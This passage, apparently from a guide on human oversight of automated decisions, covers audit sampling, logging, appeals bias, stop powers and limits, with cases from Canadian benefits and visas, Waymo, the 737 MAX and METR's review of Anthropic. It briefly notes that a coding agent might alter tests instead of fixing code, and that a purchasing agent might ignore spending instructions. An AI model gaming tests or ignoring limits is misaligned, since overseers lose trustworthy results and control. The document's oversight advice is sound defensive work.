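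Most organisations have to rely on tests, which are weaker than proofs because they cover only the examples somebody chose. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume code is correct once it passes its tests. Suppose a benefits manager who cannot program asks an agent to write a calculator for housing benefit. As tests, she can write out thirty claims with the right amounts, including one with eleven months of back pay. She should do this before she sees any results, and store the claims where the agent cannot change them, because it might otherwise alter a test instead of fixing the calculator.

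Machine checks can also save reviewers time by doing work the reviewers could do themselves. If the software may use a payroll record only when the name, date of birth and national insurance number all match the claim, it will mistake far fewer claimants for other people. Caseworkers can then spend their six minutes on whether the income was a one-off or whether the claimant's letter changes the assessment.

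A machine check does not count as human involvement under the ICO's draft criteria, so it cannot replace a validator where the law requires one. A machine check also needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for hardship or good character. If neither a person nor a machine can check an output, the approver's signature adds no protection. The organisation should then reduce the system's task to something someone can check, or do the work without the system.

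## Setting up checks after decisions have taken effect

If the welfare office pays a claimant €50 too much in March, a caseworker who notices in April can correct the next payment and agree with her how to recover the overpayment. But if the office wrongly stops her rent money in March, she may have lost her home by April. An auditor is enough when staff can reverse an error and most of its effects, they find it before those effects become permanent, and somebody can order a change.

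### How many wrong decisions build up

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 2,000 decisions a day, and a fault starts to spoil 1% of them, or 20 a day. The agency audits the software every 30 days and needs five days to repair it. If the fault appears just after an audit, it lasts 35 days and produces 700 wrong decisions:

Wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × (days until an audit finds the fault + days to repair it)

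A fault that appears at a random point between audits lasts 20 days and causes 400 wrong decisions on average. It causes at most 700 if the next audit catches it, and each audit that misses it adds another 30 days and 600 wrong decisions.

The agency would gain most by auditing more often. A weekly audit would cut the 700 errors to 240, while a repair in one day instead of five would cut them only to 620. Switching the software off as soon as the audit finds the fault would prevent the 100 errors it makes during the repair, if the agency has a controller who can switch it off and staff who can take over.

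The agency can also schedule audits according to how long claimants can manage without a payment. If a claimant can manage for ten days and the office needs five days to correct a mistake, an audit has to find the mistake within five days. A monthly audit comes too late for most such claimants, however thorough it is.

Repairing the software does not correct the decisions it already got wrong for 700 people. Their cases are somewhere among the 70,000 decided in those 35 days, and rereading every case at six minutes each would take 7,000 hours. The agency needs records that let it search for the affected cases.

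### How many cases to check

If 1% of outputs are wrong, a randomly chosen case has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that *n* cases are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. An auditor who checks 299 random cases therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. For an error rate *p*, the number of cases is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

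| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Hours, at six minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 2% | 149 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

If an auditor finds no errors in *n* random cases, he can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The welfare office's auditor checks 200 of the 3,000 grants made each month. If he finds no errors, he can be 95% confident that the month's error rate is below about 1.5%, but up to about 45 grants could still be wrong.

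These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every error he looks at. If he notices only 60% of them, he needs 498 cases instead of 299. He also needs far more cases to measure the error rate than to find one error. Estimating a rate of 1% to within roughly 0.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 cases.

Checking ten cases a day is better than checking 300 at the end of the month, and takes the same amount of work. With daily checks, the auditor has an even chance of finding a new fault that affects 1% of cases within a week, and a 95% chance within 30 days. If the fault causes 20 wrong decisions a day and takes five days to repair, finding it after seven days instead of 30 reduces the number of wrong decisions from 700 to 240. This works best if the software was nearly free of errors before. If it always makes some mistakes, one more is weak evidence of a new fault, and the auditor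 has to look for a kind of mistake that keeps recurring.

Small groups need their own samples. If claimants with a disability make up 5% of cases, a random sample of 299 will include about 15 of them, and even if all 15 decisions are right, the error rate for the group could be as high as 18%. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of this group, the auditor would need a general sample of about 5,990 cases, twenty times as many. Drawing 299 cases from the group itself gives the same chance with much less work. When working out the overall error rate, the auditor must count the group as 5% of cases, whatever its share of the cases read.

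### Spot checks in Canada's employment insurance

New information about a claimant can change the employment insurance benefit that the Canadian government owes them. This leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, and led to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department developed a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" files and send the rest to officers.

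Officers check a random selection of the claims for which the model expects no change, and do the full recalculation if a client asks about their file. The model deals with terminated or dormant claims, so few of the people affected are likely to be waiting for next week's payment. The department can still pay an underpaid claimant later. The system scored at the lowest Canadian impact level, which does not require a person to take part in each decision.

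Employment and Social Development Canada reports that the model is 90% accurate on "no change" claims. This could mean that 90% of the files the model marks "no change" need none. If so, one closed file in ten needed a change, and some of those claimants are owed money. It could also mean that the model correctly marks 90% of the claims that need no change, in which case the figure doesn't show how many closed files are wrong.

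Spot checks can settle the question. If the first reading is right, a random sample of 299 closed files should contain about 30 errors. But the assessment gives neither the number of files officers check nor the error rate at which the department would stop closing files. An organisation should choose that rate before the first audit, because it is easy to find reasons to tolerate a bad result afterwards.

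### What the logs must record

An auditor who finds one wrong decision needs to know what caused it and who else it affected. The log should let him reconstruct the case as it stood on the day:

| Record | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| The input data used at the time, with their source | See that the income belonged to a stranger, even if someone has since corrected the file |
| The output and any confidence score | Check whether confident outputs really are more often right |
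| The software version and the limits in force | Find the other cases that the same fault may have touched |
| What the reviewer saw, did and changed, and when | Tell the software's errors from the reviewer's |
| When the output took effect, and any later correction or appeal | Work out how long errors last |

The Canadian system meets part of this list. Its audit trail records every recommendation and the version of the system that made it, and the department logs overrides. If a version turned out to be faulty, the department could find every file that version had closed. But the system cannot produce reasons for its recommendations, so an auditor might know which version closed a file without knowing why.

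Logs on this scale hold a lot of personal data, so the office should limit access to them and decide when to delete them. It should keep them at least until claimants can no longer appeal.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit because they are poor evidence of how often the software is wrong. An office may be tempted to rely on them because claimants find the errors themselves and the office has to deal with their cases anyway.

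Suppose the software wrongly rejects 50 claimants who speak the office's language well and 50 who don't. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second appeal, and all of them win, the office sees 20 errors in the first group and five in the second. It might conclude that the software treats fluent speakers worse, even though it wrongly rejected the same number in each group. Appeals reveal few wrong grants, since people rarely appeal against money they have received.

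Some people don't know they have anything to dispute. If the department closed a Canadian claimant's recalculation by mistake, she may never learn that she was due a higher benefit, so she has no reason to ask about her file.

Appeals are still good evidence that a particular kind of error exists. They can also contain facts that the office's records lack, such as a letter showing that the wages belonged to someone else. When a claimant wins, the auditor should search the logs for similar cases, including those of people who never appealed. The auditor can then use the random sample to determine how common the error is.

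### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

The calculations don't cover how people cope with reviewing logs week after week. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors read anonymised conversations afterwards. Each tutor had to comment on at least five a week, saying what the assistant should have done differently. No one could have followed all 2,493 interactions live, so the tutors skipped most of them.

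Most of the tutors found the work repetitive, and seven of the eight said in the first workshop that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The researchers changed the assistant only once, in week nine, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. They revised its instructions so that it would explain context more briefly and give less away in its hints. One tutor noticed the change, but it was still unclear what effect later comments had.

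The tutors also had not agreed on what a good answer was. One realised they had judged the same thing a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen cannot solve this, because somebody has to decide what the assistant ought to do. Until somebody does, nobody can measure an error rate either. Before its first audit, the welfare office could have two auditors judge the same 50 cases separately. Their disagreements would show where the office needs a clearer rule.

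After two months, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length. Tutors liked it, and it made the task less dull. However, the cases auditors choose are not a random sample, so an office cannot use them to measure how often the system fails. The office could assign each auditor some randomly selected cases for measuring the error rate and let them choose the rest.

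The study covered eight tutors at one university, too few to show how auditors in general behave, and it examined their experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught. But an office can easily address the main complaint it reports by telling its auditors each month what it changed because of their findings, and which findings it rejected and why.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

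Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but leaves the smallest groups unexamined.

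The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool does badly can keep using it unless a law against discrimination forbids it. Employers also judge for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for the audit summaries of 391 employers and found 18. The other employers may have ignored the law or had no tool to audit, and an outsider cannot tell which.

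Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received two in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Having so few complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, much as a lack of appeals is poor evidence that software is accurate.

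Publishing findings can put pressure on an employer, so advisers who can neither publish nor order a change have less influence. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS reports that disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

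Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's A-level grades four days after students received them, following protests. By then, some universities had already filled the places that students had lost, even though four days is a very short exposure by the formula above and a grade is easy to change on paper. The advisers were in a position to object before any student had a grade, when a change would have been much less disruptive, so their lack of power mattered more than the speed of the correction.

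An organisation should therefore set out in writing what happens to an auditor's findings. In the welfare office, the auditor might be allowed to suspend one type of automatic grant when errors exceed an agreed rate. For smaller problems, the manager might have ten days to make a change or explain in writing why not.

### Internal and external auditors

An auditor on the office's own staff can see almost everything, but he works with the people whose decisions he checks. An outside auditor has fewer loyalties to them but usually has less access.

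| | Internal auditor | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Files, logs and colleagues, every day | Whatever the organisation grants or the law requires |
| Independence | Often reports to a manager who wants the system to succeed | Greater, unless the auditor needs the organisation for fees or future access |
| Power | Can get a fault repaired quickly if managers agree | Can often publish or alert a regulator, but seldom gives orders |

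The Canadian government has outside experts review its riskier systems before launch, giving them broad access but limited power. Its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells departments to provide documents, audit trails and, where possible, the model itself. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include earlier work on the system and payment for the review. The guide also warns against departments reviewing each other's systems, since each might be lenient with the other. A department may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons, and a senior official sees the report and the response before the launch. The same arrangement would suit audits of systems already in use.

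Auditors can get much deeper access, as the nonprofit METR did when it examined an AI developer's claims about its own research. Those claims were not decisions about individuals, but the difficulties are the same. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

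In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with access to only the public report would have found it much harder to argue that the threshold might have been crossed.

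However, readers cannot check the main result, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. This is a valuable term for any external auditor to ask for, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

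METR is also only partly independent. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

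Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is hard to dispute, and METR itself acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and by October Anthropic had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR has not lost access because of its criticism so far, though nobody knows whether it would after a much more damaging finding.

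Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the arrangement by arguing that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. That seems reasonable for a single assessment, but it is a weaker defence of a permanent system, because a regulator could require access and read the redacted evidence without publishing it.

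Even a regulator would need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. The tutors had the same problem on a smaller scale. A welfare office has an easier task because benefit law defines most of what counts as an error.

An office can have its own auditor check ten cases a day and pay an outsider to recheck a random sample of them once or twice a year, without seeing the auditor's verdicts. If the outsider finds errors that the internal auditor missed, the office learns how far to trust its monthly figures. The contract should give the outsider direct access to the logs, because someone who sees only the cases the office chose cannot tell what it left out.

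## Setting up live supervision, stop powers and limits

An audit comes too late to prevent harm that happens within seconds, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A controller can prevent such harm by intervening while the system runs or by setting limits before it starts. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a means of stopping them, but this helps only if someone has time to use it.

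### Whether there is time to intervene

A person can prevent harm from a running system only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). A driver who needs six seconds to take over will travel 180 metres before braking, and hard braking takes about another 65 metres. If a broken-down lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, the car will hit it before the driver takes over.

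Engineers can sometimes make an arrangement pass this test by changing one of the times. If the car warns the driver 300 metres before the lorry, six seconds is enough. At half the speed, a warning at 150 metres is enough too.

The test should use the response times of slow people, because an average hides them. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control on a motorway, and their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the slowest driver would have travelled about 770 metres before taking control. Nothing urgent was happening, so some drivers probably took their time, but a real driver may also be slow to realise that a situation is urgent.

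If no human can react fast enough, software has to intervene. Since 2014, some of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots. It acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely interrupts a pilot who is in control of the aircraft. This matters because people tend to switch off systems that interfere needlessly.

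The F-16 system uses no machine learning, but the same design can protect against mistakes by an AI system. Simple software, which engineers fully understand, checks each command from the complex controller and changes any that would break a safety rule. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely way to certify advanced flight controllers in the near term, since nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave.

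### Bainbridge's irony

Even with enough time, the person may not use it well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. One of those parts is taking over when the automation fails. This is often the hardest part of the job, and by then the person is out of practice.

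Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. An autopilot may keep compensating for an engine that is losing power, so the aircraft flies level and the pilot notices nothing. When the autopilot can no longer compensate, the pilot has to take over an aircraft that is already almost out of control.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Validators get tired too, as the experiment with coding agents showed, but each request at least gives them something to do.

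Some companies schedule breaks for this reason. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven self-driving companies in February 2026, and May Mobility told his office that it gives its remote agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. These agents give vehicles guidance, which is probably more engaging than watching a screen, so people who only monitor may need more frequent breaks.

Someone who has only been watching also understands less of what is going on, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of a computer adviser that later failed. After it failed, people who had left every decision to it took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. The slowdown was smaller for those who had shared the decisions with it.

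The manager who supervises the welfare software could therefore process a few claims by hand each week. She should also rely on an alarm to detect problems as far as possible, so that she can concentrate on working out what has gone wrong. The alarm has to be right fairly often, or she will learn to ignore it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX airliner, it overestimated how quickly pilots would react. MCAS, a conventional flight program rather than AI, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

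Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were in a worse position because their manuals did not explain MCAS before the first crash, and the false readings also set off other warnings, so they had to work out which problem to deal with first.

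A stop control is not much better than none if it leaves people with a task they cannot do. The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the part of the tail it moved. The crew of the second aircraft used them, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand. They apparently turned the power on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

When the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, pilots had to train for this failure in a simulator, which should shorten the time they need to understand it. Boeing also limited the software, which protects passengers even if the crew is slower than expected. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can never push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up with the control column.

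### How many systems one person can supervise

Watching one system all day is expensive, so organisations want each supervisor to look after several. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, propose a simple estimate of how many robots a person can handle, which they call fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot, including time spent thinking. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and each interaction takes one minute, fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is ten. After helping the first robot, the person has nine minutes to help the nine others before the first one needs help again.

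This is an upper limit because it leaves the person no free time and assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If ten robots each need help a tenth of the time, at random moments, then when a given robot needs help, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. With five robots, the chance is 34%.

A shared cause is worse, because it can set off all ten alarms at once. At one minute per alarm, the last robot then waits nine minutes. If no alarm can safely wait more than two minutes, one person can handle only three robots, however rarely the alarms occur. An organisation should therefore base its staffing on the worst hour it must handle, and use fan-out only for ordinary days.

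Olsen and Goodrich also recognise that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If an interaction takes a minute and a half instead of one minute, fan-out drops from ten to seven. They suggest measuring fan-out directly by giving someone more robots than they can manage and counting how many, on average, are working properly. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a newer model that they found more accurate than estimates from neglect time.

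How soon a robot needs attention also depends on what it does when left alone. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, the robot reaches an obstacle, stops and waits, so neglect causes only delay. A system that carries on while making mistakes needs attention much sooner.

### Waymo's remote agents

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). This ratio is possible because the agents do not watch the cars. When the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to whichever agent is free. The software keeps driving or waits, and it can use or reject the answer. Waymo wrote in a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies.

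These agents are closer to advisers than to controllers, because they cannot notice a problem that the software has missed. Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars need help. If each answer took half a minute, 43 cars could share an agent as long as each car went at least 21 minutes between requests. Outsiders cannot check how often agents help, because the companies do not publish it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to disclose the figure.

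A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how one event can overwhelm such a system. It affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights across it. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But they sometimes sent an agent a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that slow replies added to the congestion in some cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

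Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue more cheaply than hiring agents for a rare emergency. It also removes a human check, which is reasonable only if the cars handle those junctions well without it.

An agent can also give a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its software prompted an agent to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. These preliminary findings come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in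 the United States, has not yet determined the cause.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The software can probably reject a suggested path when it detects a cyclist on it. But here the agent was answering a question that the software could not answer with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. A cautious design would keep the car stopped until a second agent agreed, at least for questions where a wrong "No" could kill a child. This would make the car wait a few seconds longer behind a bus.

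Remote agents cannot help in the last moments before a collision. In another case under investigation by the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers about 23 metres in three seconds, so an agent who takes that long to answer cannot prevent a collision. Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the software for this reason.

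The time a person takes to answer matters more than the connection delays raised as a concern in the senator's report. Waymo's typical delay to its agents abroad is a quarter of a second each way. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres during the round trip and 150 metres during five seconds of reading and thinking.

### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its self-driving cars on the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

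Agents who only answer questions are a weak defence against this kind of mistake, because if the software does not recognise that a road is closed, nothing prompts it to send a question. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests that they missed it for the same reason. A fleet that runs the same software can repeat one mistake in every car, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary.

This was probably why Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, although the order covered only California. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The California halt was the company's second to freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

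The department had imposed earlier restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo had also recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs. The cars went back on the freeways and entered construction zones again, so the first correction was evidently not enough. Before anyone lifts such a limit, it would be sensible to test the cars on closures that look different from those used to design the correction.

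On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Californian restriction stays in force until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. By early December there were no reports that the department had lifted it.

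### Limits that work when nobody is watching

A limit such as a ban on freeway driving works without anyone's attention, so it protects road workers as well at three in the morning as at noon. The table applies other limits of this kind to the welfare office's claims software and to an AI agent that orders the office's supplies.

| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The purchasing agent can order from approved suppliers but cannot add a supplier | Bad orders from approved suppliers |
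| Spending cap | The agent can spend at most €2,000 a day | Waste below the cap |
| Operating conditions | The claims software handles no claim with an appeal pending | Cases in which it cannot tell that the condition applies |
| Automatic halt | The software stops after proposing 75 rejections in a day | Faults that change the total only slightly |
| Staged release | A new version handles 5% of claims at first | Rare faults, and problems that appear only at full scale |

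A spending cap makes the worst case easy to calculate. If nobody looks at the orders over a three-day weekend, the agent can waste at most €6,000. A cap of €500 on each order would not limit the total by itself, because the agent could place hundreds of orders.

An automatic halt needs a threshold that ordinary variation seldom reaches. The welfare software proposes about 50 rejections per working day. If that number varies only by chance, a threshold of 60 would halt the software about twice a month when nothing was wrong, and staff would soon get used to restarting it without checking. A threshold of 75 would cause a false halt less than once a year, but would still stop the software on a day when a broken payroll feed doubled the rejections. Real claims vary more than this, for instance after a rent increase, so the office should check past totals before choosing a number. A fault that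 adds five wrong rejections a day would stay under the threshold, so the auditor would have to find it.

Staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. Suppose a benefits agency makes 2,000 decisions a day, and a new version of its software gets 1% of them wrong. If the new version handles every case, it makes 60 wrong decisions in three days. If it handles only 5% of cases, it makes about three, and auditors can read all 300 of those cases by spending ten hours a day, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The agency should decide beforehand what result would let it move on to the next stage, because there will be pressure to move on whatever the result.

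Limits are more reliable when something outside the system enforces them. An instruction to spend no more than €2,000 works only if the purchasing agent follows it, while a payment card's daily limit applies even if the agent ignores its instructions. An outside limit still fails if someone configures it wrongly, as happened in AI testing incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. The office should therefore test a limit before relying on it, for example by placing an order for €2,001.

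### Stopping without causing harm

Stopping a system is safe only if the state it stops in is safe. A car that halts in a freeway lane may cause a crash behind it. Self-driving companies therefore aim for a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling off to the side of the road. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at two miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

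A person who helps a stopped system also needs limits on what they can do. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car themselves only as a last resort, and at no more than ten miles per hour.

A stop mechanism should not depend on the part that has failed. If a car loses its connection, a command to stop may never reach it. Motional, a self-driving car company, has designed its cars to come to a controlled stop on their own when they lose contact with a remote agent. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car.

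Stops that are safe individually can cause problems in combination. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS points out that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Someone has to decide which car moves first. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

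Office software can also stop at a bad moment. If claims software stops after recording a grant but before sending the payment, the claimant has a letter but no money. If staff then restart it carelessly, it may pay the claimant twice. The software should finish or cancel the case in progress before stopping, and list any unfinished cases.

Somebody also has to do the work while the system is off. The welfare office receives about 200 claims each working day. If a claim takes half an hour by hand, five caseworkers can process 70 a day between them, and the queue grows by 130 a day. After two weeks 1,300 people are waiting, some of them unable to pay their rent. The manager will hesitate to stop the system if this is the result, and she may wait too long.

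A narrower stop does less damage. If the broken payroll feed only makes incomes look too high, the office can hold rejections and keep sending out grants. Caseworkers then have about 100 claims a day to check, and the queue grows by 30 a day instead of 130.

California took a similar approach when it closed only the freeways to Waymo. The company reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This figure does not show how safe the cars are on freeways. But if it is roughly right for city streets, taking the whole fleet off the road could have led to more injuries, because many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead.

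## Choosing and revising the level in three worked cases

An organisation that uses AI for several decisions will usually need a different mix of validators, auditors and controllers for each. It can work out the mix in seven steps:

1. Divide the work into separate decisions, and list approvals apart from refusals.
2. Find the legal minimum for each decision. No later step may go below it.
3. Set apart the decisions that a person should make for ethical reasons, even if software would make fewer mistakes.
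4. Test whether each role can work. A validator must have time to read the case and must prevent more harm than she causes. An auditor must find errors while staff can still reverse them. A controller must be able to act before the harm occurs, or set limits that work when nobody is watching.
5. State how much harm is acceptable, then choose the least costly combination of roles that keeps harm within that limit.
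6. Try the combination on a small scale and measure the harm.
7. Write down what would make the organisation loosen or tighten human involvement, and who decides.

The order prevents some expensive mistakes. A welfare office in the EU that compared costs first might choose an auditor for rejections, build its software around that choice, and only then learn that the law requires a validator. People also have to set the limit on harm before they compare costs, or they will end up accepting whatever harm the cheapest option causes. A reasonable starting point for that limit is the harm staff cause now, without the software.

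Not deploying the system is the right answer if the law requires a validator but nobody available can judge the output, or if every affordable combination exceeds the limit. This may apply to only one decision. For example, the welfare office could give up automatic rejections and still let the software match payroll records.

### Canadian visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using software in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. It added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026).

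The software sends complex applications to an officer for a full review. It approves the eligibility of routine applications, meaning that the applicant meets the requirements for a visit. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible, which includes checking security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

Officers wrote some of the rules for what counts as routine, and machine learning produced others from past files. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the rules are if-then statements, that people review them before use, and that the software cannot change them on its own. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

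IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, puts the software at Level II on the Canadian impact scale. The law does not require a person to make the final decision at that level, but IRCC has an officer make it anyway. IRCC is less strict about the electronic travel authorization, which many visitors who don't need a visa must get before they fly. Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that software can give some of those applications final approval.

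The officer is a validator for the visa, because Canada issues no visa without an officer's approval. For eligibility alone, the software's approval stands unless the officer overturns it, so the officer is only a controller with a chance to intervene. An officer who is busy with the security check may never recheck eligibility.

It makes sense to automate approvals but not refusals. If the software wrongly approves someone's eligibility, an officer still sees the file before Canada issues a visa. But if it wrongly refused a woman who wanted to attend her father's funeral, a correction a month later would be useless to her. Automating the easy approvals also saves time, and IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the software makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster.

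However, the arrangement leaves refusals largely unchecked. IRCC sends some automatic approvals to officers for a full review, to check that the system is fair and works as intended, but its 2022 account describes no such check on refusals. Officers make the refusal decisions, but the software determines which applicants face a full review, which could affect the outcome.

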